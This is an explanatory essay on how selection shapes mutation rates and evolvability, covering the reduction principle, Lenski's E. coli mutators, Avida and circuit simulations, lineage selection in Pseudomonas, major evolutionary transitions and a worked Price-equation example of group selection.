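Suppose all mutations are harmful and 5% of the best type's offspring have one. The best type keeps a steady share of the population only if its advantage over the average exactly replaces these losses, so average fitness must be 95% of the best type's. Now a gene appears that halves the mutation rate. When members of the best type carry this gene, 97.5% of their offspring are free of new mutations instead of 95%. This group grows by about 2.6% per generation (0.975/0.95 ≈ 1.026). The gene spreads because more of its carriers' offspring are as fit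 as their parents, even though it gives no individual extra offspring.

Geneticists study such cases with modifier genes, which alter how traits pass to the next generation but have no direct effect on fitness. In 1972 Marcus Feldman proved for some simple cases that only modifiers that reduce recombination can invade a population near equilibrium. Recombination breaks up combinations of genes that have already done well, much as mutation damages single genes. Later work found the same result for mutation and migration. *An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci* (Altenberg, 2009) states the general form, known as the reduction principle, which is that populations near a balance between selection and the processes that produce variation will evolve lower rates of those processes. In 2017 Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman proved it for mutation, recombination and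 migration, however closely the modifier is linked to the genes under selection.

*The Evolution of Dispersal in Random Environments* (2011) describes a rival to the reduction principle. In the early 1970s, Samuel Karlin and James McGregor proposed that modifiers evolve in whichever direction raises the population's mean fitness. That would have come closer to tuning variation for the population's benefit, but the proposal turned out to be false, and only the reduction principle held up.

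Its assumptions are strict. The usual models assume an infinite population with random mating, a modifier that doesn't directly affect fitness, and constant selection that doesn't depend on how common each type is. They also assume the modifier scales all the changes it controls by the same factor. When a population is still adapting, or the environment keeps changing, selection can favor higher rates.

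Higher rates can also evolve near equilibrium if the modifier controls only part of what produces variation. A gene for more recombination may spread when mutation also occurs outside its control, and some biologists have based an explanation of sex on this exception. When a modifier affects the mutation rates of several genes at once, Altenberg shows that some of those rates can rise if others fall enough. The principle does not apply to genes that make no difference to fitness at equilibrium.

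### The drift barrier

In an infinite population at equilibrium, the reduction principle would push the mutation rate towards zero. Real populations are finite, and the geneticist Michael Lynch has argued that genetic drift stops the decline. *Evolution of mutation rates in hypermutable populations of Escherichia coli* (Singh, Hyun and Sniegowski, 2017) explains that drift largely determines the fate of a mutation whose effect on fitness is smaller than about one divided by the effective population size. The effective population size is the size of an idealised population in which chance would have the same influence. As the mutation rate falls, each further improvement in copying or repair prevents fewer harmful mutations, until the benefit is too small for selection to preserve the improvement, a point Lynch calls the drift barrier.

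If raising the ancestor's mutation rate 100-fold lowers fitness by 1%, as in the flasks, the ancestor's own mutations lower its fitness by roughly 0.01%. A gene that cut its mutation rate by a tenth would recover a tenth of that loss, or one part in 100,000. Selection would favour the gene in a population of 10 million, but chance would mostly decide its fate in a population of 10,000. If each improvement cuts the rate by a tenth, a population ten times smaller stops improving at a mutation rate ten times higher.

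Some evidence supports this pattern. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* cites Lynch's observation that organisms with smaller effective populations may have higher mutation rates per letter of DNA. But accurate copying can also have direct disadvantages, and Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) note in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* that these might explain the very high mutation rates of RNA viruses. In both explanations, the rate doesn't depend on how much variation the species will need. The drift barrier, for example, would leave small populations with more mutations per genome even if they had nothing to adapt to.

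### Rates that rose and fell in the flasks

Lenski's populations began far from any fitness peak and reproduced asexually, both of which favor mutators. In 1997, Paul Sniegowski led the first study of mutators in these populations and found mutation rates about 100 times the ancestor's in three of the twelve. Sniegowski (2017) dates these increases to generations 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500. By generation 50,000, six of the twelve had become mutators. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Lamrabet, Martin and colleagues, 2019) reports that most of these lines later evolved lower rates.

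Wielgoss and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population*, traced one population whose mutation rate first rose about 150-fold. Later, two separate lines acquired mutations in another repair gene that reduced the rate by 40–60%, and both spread as the room for further adaptation shrank. In the LTEE, a partial reduction may be easier to evolve than a return to the ancestral rate. Halving the rate removes half of the mutator's 1% fitness disadvantage but still leaves it with about 50 times as many beneficial mutations as a cell with the ancestral rate.

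Another population did return to roughly its ancestral rate. Maddamsetti and Grant (2020), in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, trace both changes to a repair gene that contains the same six letters three times in a row. A fourth copy disabled the gene early in the experiment, and a version with three copies took over by generation 42,250. Copying enzymes often slip on repeated sequences, so this kind of damage is unusually easy to reverse. (In 2025 Barnett and colleagues reported an experiment in which selection favoured a similar repeat because it helped bacteria switch rapidly between two states.)

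The rise and fall match the theory, with high rates spreading while large gains were available and lower rates spreading afterwards. But the differences between the flasks count against the idea that selection was adjusting the rate to the population's needs. All twelve populations had the same ancestor, food and schedule, yet only six became mutators for point mutations. Maddamsetti and Grant found a clear later fall in the rate of new point mutations in three of those six and a slight one in a fourth. Three of the other populations had a raised rate of a different kind of change, the insertion of mobile pieces of DNA. If selection reliably found the best rate for these conditions, we would expect the populations to converge. If mutators spread by hitchhiking, we would expect luck to play a much larger role, since a mutator has only a small chance of spreading in any particular sweep.

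More mutations do not always speed up adaptation, either. In the experiments reported in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment*, bacteria that started with high mutation rates ended up no fitter than ordinary ones, and their mutation rates converged on the ordinary rate. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) found a mutation rate, within the range that occurs in the wild, above which further increases hinder adaptation.

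Mutators don't always decline quickly, either. In *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria* (2020), Ramiro, Durão and colleagues followed *E. coli* in the guts of mice and found lines that mutated at up to 1,000 times the normal rate. These coexisted with ordinary lines for more than 1,000 generations, which suggests that most of their mutations did very little harm there. In *Mutation bias and GC content shape antimutator invasions* (2019), Couce and Tenaillon argue that experiments disagree partly because different mutators produce different kinds of mutation.

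### Winners that started behind

Second-order selection doesn't require a difference in mutation rate, because two lines that produce equally many mutations can still differ in how useful those mutations are. *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (2011), by Woods, Barrick and colleagues, reports such a case in a frozen sample from generation 500 of one of Lenski's populations.

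Some cells in the sample carried two mutations that would later take over the population, and others belonged to lines that would die out. The researchers compared two clones of each kind. All four were 13–23% fitter than the ancestor, but the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed the same, the eventual winners would have gone extinct in about 350 more generations.

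To find out whether the winners had been lucky, Woods and colleagues restarted evolution from each clone ten times and let it run for 883 generations. The first beneficial mutations to spread had larger benefits in the winners' populations, but they only narrowed the fitness gap to about 4.5%. After several more mutations, descendants of the winners were on average 2.1% fitter than descendants of the losers. The winners' descendants were more likely to come out ahead, but some of the losers' descendants still beat some of them.

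The winners and losers had acquired almost the same number of mutations, 16 in the four sequenced descendants of the winners and 15 in the four from the losers, so a higher mutation rate didn't explain the winners' success. The losers had an early mutation in a gene that affects how DNA coils. It helped at first, but it removed most or all of the benefit of later changes to a regulatory gene called *spoT*. One such change gives the ancestor an advantage of about 9%. Mutations in *spoT* appeared in 6 of the 20 replays begun with winners and in none of the 20 begun with losers.

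So the less fit line won because it still had a good option that its competitor had lost, and nothing in the flask needed to represent that option. The winners also had to survive long enough to acquire several more mutations, which was easier in a large population with a modest fitness gap. The evidence comes from two pairs of clones from a single population. Michael Desai, an evolutionary biologist, told Akst in *Evolvability, observed* that the question is how common such interactions are, and that selection on them in natural populations would depend on many things biologists don't understand.

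### Evolved rates and the best rate

Researchers can judge how well selection sets the mutation rate only if they know which rate would have been best. The best rate is hard to find for bacteria but easy to find for digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space in a simulated world. Clune and colleagues used Avida, a system in which programs copied themselves faster if they could perform certain logical operations.

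Populations of programs first evolved for about 15,000 generations at 15 fixed mutation rates, with 50 populations at each rate. The best long-term rate was about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. In a second set of runs, each program inherited its own mutation rate, with small random changes. The rate ended far below the best one, wherever it started.

| Mutation rate | Final fitness relative to the ancestor (average power of ten) |
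|---|---|
| Fixed at the best rate | 14.5 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 10 | 4.6 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 0.001 | 1.2 |

When populations started with too high a mutation rate, the rate fell past the best value and continued to fall. Populations that started with too low a rate evolved somewhat higher ones for a while, but these stayed at less than a hundredth of the best rate. Changing the ancestor, the number of rewarded operations, the environment or the way rates mutated didn't alter the outcome.

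Competition over short periods explains why. When the researchers mixed programs that had the mutation rate that was best in the long term with otherwise identical programs that never mutated, the non-mutating programs drove the others extinct in fewer than 40 generations in all 50 runs. Programs that never mutate can't adapt any further, but their offspring are always as good as they are.

Clune and colleagues suspected that the shape of the fitness landscape made the difference. They built simple landscapes in which a population had to keep moving between two peaks as the seasons changed. With no valley between the peaks, or only a narrow one, mutation rates evolved close to the best value, and these populations did slightly better than ones with a fixed rate. Crossing a wide valley requires several mutations that are harmful or useless until the last one arrives. As the valley widened,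 the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell, eventually by orders of magnitude. A lower rate makes a crossing less likely, so the population spends longer on the old peak, which favours a still lower rate.

Selection for short-term gains doesn't always push the mutation rate down. University of New Mexico's *Mutation Rate Evolution* argues that it biases asexual populations towards ever higher rates. A mutator that spreads with a beneficial mutation gains at once, whereas a line with a lower rate gains only slowly, as it accumulates fewer harmful mutations than its competitors. In a related model, the rate keeps rising until the population collapses. Clune and colleagues reply that this runaway increase seems to assume a smooth landscape, where the next beneficial mutation is always within reach. On both views, selection responds to whichever effect comes first.

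### How far ahead selection can reach

Another Avida experiment tested the importance of timing directly. On a landscape with a wide valley, programs with the best long-term rate, 0.24 mutations per genome, competed against programs with a rate of 0.06. The higher rate took over within 300 generations in 149 of 250 runs when all the programs started on the lower peak. It took over in 242 when a single program with the higher rate started on the far side of the valley, so that its line didn't have to wait for the crossing.

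The same comparison of times explains the other cases. The *E. coli* mutator in the earlier calculation loses about 1% of its relative numbers per generation, so a typical line has about 100 generations to produce a winner. The eventual winners in the sample that Woods and colleagues studied had about 350 generations to catch up, and did. In the first Avida experiment, the best long-term mutation rate didn't produce the highest fitness until about generation 230, but competitors that never mutated could win within 40 generations.

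Selection can therefore change how much variation arises, in a useful direction, without an evaluator or any prediction of the benefit, provided that the extra variation is beneficial before the lineage producing it dies out. In some of the flask populations, this let mutation rates rise during rapid adaptation and fall afterwards, but no one has shown that the resulting rates were the best possible.

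The researchers found Avida's best rate by trying 15 rates, running each one to the end and keeping the one that gave the highest final fitness. They acted as an evaluator with a long horizon and a fixed criterion, and the rate they found produced populations billions of times fitter than those in which the rate evolved. This is evidence for using an evaluator to improve the search itself, even though evolution can improve organisms without one. Engineers who let mutation rates evolve inside their own programs have had similar results. According to Clune and colleagues, this worked on toy problems, but on harder ones the rates usually settled at poor values, and a high fixed rate will often do better.

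## Can selection bias variation towards what will be useful?

A higher mutation rate gives a lineage more variants of every kind, including many more harmful ones. A lineage would benefit more if a larger share of its mutations were useful. The eventual winners that Woods and colleagues studied had an advantage like this, but it came from the order in which mutations happened to arise. Selection can build up such advantages only if lineages differ in how genetic changes affect their traits, and pass those differences on.

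### How genes map onto traits

Biologists call the relation between changes in genes and the resulting changes in traits the genotype-phenotype map. Failures in computing helped to show why it matters. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, describe an attempt from 1959 to evolve computer programs by randomly changing their code. Almost every change scrambled what the program did, so selection had nothing to work with. In 1992 John Koza succeeded by swapping whole branches of a program's structure instead. Both projects used variation and selection, but they differed in how they represented a program and in what a mutation did to it. (The Wagner of this paper is Günter Wagner, not Andreas Wagner, who wrote about second-order selection.)

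Wagner and Altenberg distinguish variation, the differences that exist between individuals now, from variability, the tendency to vary. Variability is like solubility, which sugar has even when dry. They also compare the map from genotype to phenotype to a typewriter. Monkeys hitting keys are very unlikely to produce a line of Shakespeare, but they are more likely to than monkeys with pencil and paper, because typewriters produce only letters.

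Modularity is one helpful property of a map. Many genes affect several traits at once, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Suppose a mutation is as likely to harm as to help each trait it affects, independently of the others. A mutation that affects one trait then has an even chance of doing no harm, but one that affects ten has only about a one in a thousand chance. In a modular map, a gene mostly affects traits that serve the same function, so a change to the eye is unlikely to damage the leg. In 1995, for example, researchers activated a gene called *eyeless* in the wings, legs and antennae of fruit flies, and complete extra eyes grew there, with corneas and cells that responded to light.

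It is harder to explain how modularity evolved, because it is a property of how organisms vary and may give an individual no benefit. Wagner and Altenberg suggest that selection often pushes one trait in a new direction while holding others steady, which favours genes that uncouple the traits. In a simulation of this, mutations came to have larger effects on the trait that was changing and smaller effects on the one that wasn't, but this happened over about 4,000 generations. Genomes may also tend to keep the new genes that disturb established functions least. Wagner and Altenberg thought biologists knew too little to say how plausible these explanations were.

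The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart proposed a broader theory, called facilitated variation. As Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) explain in *Facilitated Variation*, the theory holds that small random mutations often have large, workable effects because organisms already contain machinery that can respond to them. If a mutation raises the level of a growth signal in an embryo's limb bud, the bones, muscles, blood vessels and nerves all grow to match. The signal only triggers existing processes and doesn't specify how to build a longer limb. Many mutations can likewise change the shape of a finch's beak by altering the level of one signal.

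*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) describes a simpler case, the contingency loci of disease-causing bacteria. These are stretches of DNA that mutate unusually often. They typically contain a short repeated sequence in a gene that affects how the cell interacts with its surroundings. Copying slips can add or remove a repeat, as in the repair gene from Lenski's flasks, and so turn the gene off or on again. An infection therefore contains cells in several states, and some may survive an immune response that kills the rest. Most of the genome keeps its ordinary mutation rate, so the bacteria avoid much of the damage that a mutator suffers.

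### Past environments as training data

Parter and colleagues tested whether a helpful map could evolve by itself. They evolved simulated circuits made of simple logic gates, each with four inputs that could be 0 or 1. One goal was to compute

$$(x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ OR } (w \text{ XOR } z),$$

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. Some populations had this goal throughout. For others, the goal changed every 20 generations, with one XOR replaced by EQ, which gives 1 if the inputs are the same. The replacement reverses the correct answer for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, but the goals have the same overall structure.

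After a few thousand generations, the circuits that had evolved under changing goals could adapt to each change of goal with one or two mutations, often within a single generation. Circuits that had evolved under a constant goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt to a new one. In the circuits that adapted quickly, a single mutation at certain positions in the genome converted one part of the circuit from XOR to EQ without changing the rest.

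The circuits also adapted faster to some new goals. Parter and colleagues mixed the two kinds of population and set them a goal that neither had evolved under. When the goal combined familiar parts in a new way, descendants of the flexible circuits took over in about 75% of runs. When one part of the goal was new, they took over in about 70%. Neither kind had an advantage when the goal was chosen at random. The results were weaker for simulated RNA molecules, which adapted faster to new combinations of familiar parts but not to new parts.

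A program scored each circuit by the share of inputs for which it gave the correct output, so these populations did have an evaluator. But the score measured only performance on the current goal and did not measure how easily a circuit could change. Flexible circuits also usually contained more gates than necessary. When the goal stopped changing and small circuits had a slight advantage, flexibility declined within a few tens of generations.

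In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) propose that evolution and learning follow common principles. A learning system can use past experience to respond well to new cases without foreseeing them, so an evolving population might be able to do the same. Past environments would be like the examples used to train a neural network, and future environments like the examples used to test it.

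Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, used the comparison to make predictions. They simulated a network of genes that controlled the development of an insect-like body with four features, such as wings and antennae. Each feature had two useful forms. Eight combinations of these forms were targets, but the network evolved towards only three of them, in turn. The researchers then gave the genes random starting levels and recorded which bodies developed.

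| Conditions during evolution | Bodies that the network tended to produce |
|---|---|
| Target changes every 2 generations | One compromise that matched none of the three targets |
| Target changes every 4 million generations | The first target only |
| Target changes every 40,000 generations | All three targets and, less often, three new combinations |
| Moderate switching, with a cost for each connection between genes | All eight combinations |

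Machine-learning researchers would call the third result overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. With moderate switching and no penalty for connections, the network at first got better at producing both the old targets and the unseen ones. Later it kept improving on the old targets but got worse on the unseen ones. Engineers often reduce overfitting by penalising complicated models or adding noise to the training examples. In the simulation, adding noise to the targets helped slightly, and penalising each connection helped a great deal.

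The cost worked because it removed weak connections. Genes that contribute to the same feature vary together in every target, so the connections between them become strong. Different features may occur together in the three training targets only by coincidence, which produces weaker connections. Without these weaker connections, the features can combine freely.

These results don't depend on competition between more and less evolvable lineages. Kouvaris and colleagues represented the whole population by one genotype and accepted a mutation only if it raised fitness in the current environment. The network came to produce useful new bodies as a side effect of selection for matching the current target with few or weak connections.

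### Replacing the lineages that fail

Barnett and colleagues tried to select for evolvability itself in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can switch by mutation between a form that makes cellulose and one that doesn't. Cells that make cellulose form a mat at the surface of the liquid, which gives cells that don't make it a place to live. Those other cells then use up the oxygen below, which favours mutants that can form a mat again.

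There were four metapopulations, each a group of eight lineages that could replace one another. Each lineage went through the same cycle:

1. A single cellulose-making type grew in a vial for six days.
2. The researchers spread a sample on a plate and looked for colonies that made no cellulose. If they found any, they used one to start a new vial.
3. After three days, they looked for a colony that made cellulose again, and used it to start the next round.
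4. If a lineage failed to produce the required type, they discarded it and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.

Each vial started from one colony, so every switch required a new mutation. The replacement rule produced lineage selection, in which whole lines of descent survive and multiply at different rates. A lineage could be replaced even if its cells grew quickly.

Mutators took over two of the metapopulations, with mutation rates about 300 and 350 times normal. In a third, every lineage failed at the 48th switch. The remaining metapopulation went through 80 switches, and its general mutation rate stayed the same, but a single gene became extremely prone to mutation.

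The change involved a seven-letter sequence, GGTGCCC, near the start of a gene that helps to keep cellulose production switched off. Cells read genes in groups of three letters. An extra copy of the sequence adds seven letters, which shifts all the later groups and disables the gene, so the cell makes cellulose. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene, and so does gaining two more, because 21 extra letters make seven complete groups. Copies are gained or lost more often as their number grows. With five extra copies, mutations of this kind in the gene were more than 10,000 times as common as in the ancestor.

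Earlier mutations had made the first duplication more likely. Before the successful lineages spread, the gene had acquired 24 mutations in or just next to it, each of which switched the cells to the type they needed at the time. Some weakened the gene's product, and others compensated by increasing the gene's transcription, which reached 30 times its original level. Heavily transcribed DNA tends to mutate more, and slips in this gene had become three times as frequent before it gained its first lasting extra copy. Each mutation had an immediate benefit, but its effect on later mutations mattered more in the long run.

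Once switching by changes in the repeat became common, the share of lineages that failed at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. At those rates, a lineage's chance of surviving ten switches in a row rises from 5% to 35%. Faster switching also seems to have given the bacteria more time to adapt in other ways. When a change in the repeat stopped cells from making cellulose, 21% of the switches came with an additional mutation, compared with 6% when cells switched by other means. Some of these mutations were beneficial.

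### How much did the replacement rule do?

The experiment needed the replacement rule to last. If a quarter of the lineages fail at each switch and none are replaced, eight lineages will shrink to an average of fewer than one after eight switches. Barnett and colleagues found that all four metapopulations would have died out early without replacement.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the rule also shaped the repeat. Under the original rule, lineages that had gained many copies kept going back to one copy, because a vial contained enough cells to produce the required mutant anyway. The researchers then started 32 lineages from a type with one extra copy, cut the population 30-fold and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. All the lineages that made the first switch by losing their extra copy failed at the next switch. After ten switches, the survivors had an average of eight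 extra copies, and some had 16.

The researchers decided which two types counted, checked the plates for them and discarded the lineages that failed, so they evaluated the bacteria's present form. They did not select lineages for their mutation rates or for having a repeat. The bias arose because lineages that could switch easily were more likely to pass the next check.

The rule was also much stricter than most natural conditions, and Barnett and colleagues call their regime "contrived". They argue that infections come closest to it. A pathogen population may repeatedly shrink to a few cells and then have to produce new variants to survive the immune system, which would explain why contingency loci are common in such bacteria. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, go further, saying the experiment proves that evolvability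 is more than a by-product. The experiment does show that lineage selection can refine a mutation-prone sequence, but only one of four metapopulations evolved one, and a single success under a strict rule is weak evidence of how often this happens in nature.

### Alternating environments without a replacement rule

Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, found a similar bias in Avida, the world of self-copying programs that Clune and colleagues used to study mutation rates. In this experiment, the programs displaced one another by reproducing, so nobody replaced failed lineages. The experiment had two environments, A and B, and tasks that sped up a program in one slowed it down in the other.

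Each condition had 20 populations, which evolved for about 30,000 generations at a fixed rate of about one mutation per ten offspring. The researchers then took the most common program from each population and made every version of it that differed by one or two instructions, which came to more than three million versions. They counted how many of these were perfectly adapted to whichever environment the original program was not adapted to.

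| Environment during evolution | Median number of mutants adapted to the other environment |
|---|---|
| Switched between A and B about every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |
| Switched between A and B about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Changed at random about every 30 generations | 16 |
| Always A | 1 |
| Always B | 0 |

The highest figure is only about 1.5% of the mutants, but it is tens of thousands of times the figure for a constant environment. Equally frequent but random environmental change had little effect, so the bias depended on the same two environments returning. Kumawat and colleagues conclude that regular switching kept successful lineages near a boundary between the two kinds of program, where a small change was enough to cross it. Because the populations could not satisfy both environments at once, they may have needed this flexibility more than organisms that can adjust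 during their lifetimes.

The researchers next gave the programs 127 new tasks. Populations that had evolved with a fixed mutation rate all did about equally well, whatever their history, so having many mutants suited to A or B did not help. In other runs, where the mutation rate had been free to evolve, the groups differed. Programs from the environment that switched every 30 generations acquired a median of 42.3 new tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor and 17.9 for programs whose environment had switched every three generations. When the researchers transferred the evolved rates to programs from the fixed-rate runs, the differences between the groups reappeared.

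Kumawat and colleagues also argue that changing environments can lead selection to a good mutation rate, which selection failed to find in Clune's experiments. The evidence is mixed. Populations that started with 0.001 mutations per instruction ended at a median of 0.00092, close to the rates that produced the most useful mutants, but those that started at 0.0001 ended at only 0.00019. The starting rate should have mattered less if selection reliably found the best one.

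### Is evolvability mostly a by-product?

Michael Lynch, and separately Paul Sniegowski and Helen Murphy, have doubted that selection often favours evolvability for its own sake. The main reason for doubt is that, as with mutators, a mutation that only makes later ones more useful may die out before it brings any benefit. In sexual species, it gains little even if the benefit comes. Selection between lineages could favour it, but this is usually much weaker than selection between individuals.

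Robustness, the ability to function despite mutations, faces a similar obstacle. It can increase evolvability by letting a population accumulate harmless mutations that later become useful. But Andreas Wagner explains that selection can favour robustness for its effect on later mutations only if the population size multiplied by the rate of neutral mutations exceeds one. Some viruses and microbes may meet this condition, but many plants and animals don't.

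Evolvability can also seem to increase without any selection. In *Evolvability Is Inevitable* (2013), simulated organisms drifted at random between niches, and some changed niche more readily than others. These more evolvable organisms spread across more niches, which made evolvability look more common than it was. Suppose 90 organisms that never change niche share one, and ten evolvable organisms occupy ten others. Only a tenth of the organisms are evolvable, but a sample of one organism from each niche would include ten evolvable organisms out of eleven.

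The simulations by Kouvaris and colleagues also fit the by-product view, because their network generalised without any selection between lineages. On this view, selection for something else, such as economy, may make a population better at producing good variants, and the resulting bias is no less useful.

Andreas Wagner replies to the sceptics that one mutation can raise both fitness and evolvability. He and his colleagues evolved a yellow fluorescent protein in *E. coli* for four generations. They kept only the brightest 20% of the yellow cells in some populations, and any yellow cell in others. They then selected every population for green light. The populations that had been under strong selection for yellow turned green faster and became brighter. Several of their mutations had helped the protein fold correctly, which made it brighter straight away and better able to tolerate the mutations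 that turned it green.

*Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein* (Wagner, 2023) analyses fitness measurements for thousands of variants of two molecules to find out how common such mutations are. A beneficial mutation counts as enhancing evolvability if it raises the average fitness of the molecule's neighbours, the variants one mutation away, by more than it raises the fitness of the molecule itself. Suppose that a molecule has a fitness of 0.60 and its neighbours average 0.40. A mutation that raises the molecule's fitness to 0.70 counts if the mutant's neighbours average 0.55, but not if they average 0.50, because both increases are then 0.10.

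| | Bacterial protein | Yeast RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Variants measured | 7,882 | 4,176 |
| Mutations that raise both fitness and evolvability | 0.39% | 5.7% |
| The same figure after shuffling the fitness values at random | 0.0013% | 1.8% |
| Next mutations that are beneficial, without such a mutation | 20.6% | 34.3% |
| Next mutations that are beneficial, after such a mutation | 36.3% | 50.9% |

These mutations can spread before they bring any later benefit, which answers the objection about timing. But direct selection doesn't favor them over other beneficial mutations. Their immediate benefit was about the same as that of the others in the protein, and less than half as large in the RNA. Wagner accepts that when one mutation has both effects, selection for evolvability can't fully explain the increase. The measurements also cover changes at only three positions in the protein and ten in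 the RNA, so the percentages may not apply to whole molecules, let alone whole genomes.

### What the apparent foresight consists of

The repeat makes *Pseudomonas* switch type more often. The bacteria mutate whether or not a change in their surroundings is coming, though they can look as if they are preparing for one. When Barnett and colleagues left colonies with five extra copies on a plate for three days, patches of the other type appeared in them, although no switch was due.

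The repeat is also not an evaluator. If a researcher added more copies, the cells' offspring would switch more often, but the conditions in the vial and the replacement rule would still determine which offspring lasted. The same is true of the trigger positions in the logic circuits. In both cases, selection had changed the source of variation, but a separate selector still had to test the variants.

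This helps with the future only if the future resembles the past in the right way. The three bodies that Kouvaris and colleagues used as targets were not enough to show which combinations would be useful next. Penalizing connections led to the right combinations because the researchers had built every target from features that could vary independently. If a certain kind of wing had worked only with a certain kind of tail, removing the connection between them would have produced more bodies that failed.

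## What do the major evolutionary transitions show?

In all of those experiments, selection changed how organisms varied, but not how they reproduced. Over the history of life, the thing that reproduces has sometimes changed too. Animals descend from single cells that lived and divided alone. In a human body, trillions of cells live and die together, and only eggs and sperm can leave descendants outside it. Biologists call it a major transition when formerly independent units come to reproduce as one. The term also covers the appearance of new ways to pass on information.

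### Eight transitions, then seven

The idea of major transitions owes most to the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) wrote that there is no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, and no evidence that they do. Yet animals are more complex than single cells, and cells with a nucleus (eukaryotic cells) are more complex than bacteria. The two biologists suggested that a series of changes in how life stores and transmits information might explain these differences. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists their original eight transitions, which Szathmáry (2015) reduced to seven in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*.

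| 1995 list | 2015 revision |
|---|---|
| Replicating molecules gather in compartments | Protocells (the first simple cells) |
| Separate genes join into chromosomes | Part of the origin of protocells |
| DNA and proteins take over from RNA | The genetic code and bacteria-like cells |
| Eukaryotic cells | Eukaryotic cells |
| Sex | Part of the origin of eukaryotic cells |
| – | Plastids, in which plants and algae photosynthesise |
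| Multicellular organisms | Multicellular organisms |
| Colonies | Animal societies with non-reproducing castes |
| Human societies | Societies with language |

Szathmáry removed sex because mating pairs do not produce further mating pairs or become parts of anything larger. He added plastids because they descend from bacteria that a eukaryotic cell engulfed long after the similar event that produced mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy.

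### What a transition changes

The clearest change is in the unit that reproduces. The ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria, but a mitochondrion can now multiply only inside a cell. The biologist David Queller calls this kind of transition egalitarian, because it joins unlike partners that each keep reproducing. In a fraternal transition, such as the origin of animals, the partners are close relatives, and some can stop reproducing.

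The inheritance system can change as well. Szathmáry explains that new systems usually begin by passing on only a few types, and later can transmit far more types than there will ever be individuals. For example, a strand of 100 nucleotides has about $10^{60}$ possible sequences.

Transitions also divide labour. Before the genetic code, RNA molecules probably had to do the cell's chemical work and also be easy to copy. More kinds of building block would have made them better at the work but harder to copy accurately. Once cells could make proteins from genetic instructions, proteins did most of the chemical work without having to be copied themselves.

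Together, these changes alter what it takes to succeed. A free-living bacterium does well if it divides faster than its neighbours. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria but depend on the survival of the cell around them, so one that divided faster than its neighbours could weaken that cell. The same trait can therefore help before a transition and do harm afterwards, although nobody has revised a standard.

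We can't rank two variants by how many descendants they leave until we specify which descendants to count and over what period. A biologist who counts mitochondria after a week may rank the variants differently from one who counts cells after a thousand generations. Someone who thinks improvement requires a fixed criterion could reply that selection always favours whatever leaves the most descendants, but they would first have to specify what to count and for how long.

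A transition can also begin because of an immediate benefit, with new possibilities following as a by-product. Suppose an early cell needs ten different genes and carries four loose copies of each when it divides. If each copy goes to either daughter at random, a daughter has only a 52% chance of receiving all ten genes. If each set of ten is joined in a chromosome, the chance is 94%, so inheritance is more reliable. Szathmáry cites models in which benefits like this spread chromosomes even though longer molecules take more time to copy. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* points out that organisms with chromosomes could then evolve gene networks that were not possible with loose genes.

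### Selection within and between groups

An individual that joins a group can exploit it. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, defectors took over a population that mixed at random. Dividing the population into groups can change the result, and the Price equation shows how.

Treat each group $k$ as an individual, with its average trait $Z_k$ as its trait and its average number of offspring $W_k$ as its fitness. Any change inside a group then belongs to the transmission term. Applying the equation again inside each group shows that selection among its members causes this change, provided that offspring match their parents. The result is

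$$W\,\Delta Z = \mathrm{Cov}(W_k, Z_k) + \mathrm{E}\big(\mathrm{Cov}_k(w,z)\big).$$

The between-group term, $\mathrm{Cov}(W_k,Z_k)$, is positive if groups with more of the trait grow more. The within-group term is the average covariance between fitness and the trait inside each group.

Suppose one group of ten has 8 cooperators and another has 2. If a share $p$ of a group cooperates, each cooperator leaves $5p$ offspring and each defector leaves $1+5p$. Everyone has more offspring in a group with more cooperators, but a defector always has one more than a cooperator in the same group.

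| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 4 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Offspring per defector | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 32 of 42 (76%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

Cooperation becomes rarer in each group but more common overall, because the more cooperative group produces most of the offspring. The between-group term is 0.36 and the within-group term is −0.16, so they sum to 0.20. Dividing by the average fitness of 3 gives the overall rise in cooperation of about 0.07.

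The gain doesn't last if the groups simply keep growing. Cooperators peak at about 64% of the total after three generations and fall below 1% by the twelfth. Cooperation can persist only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups.

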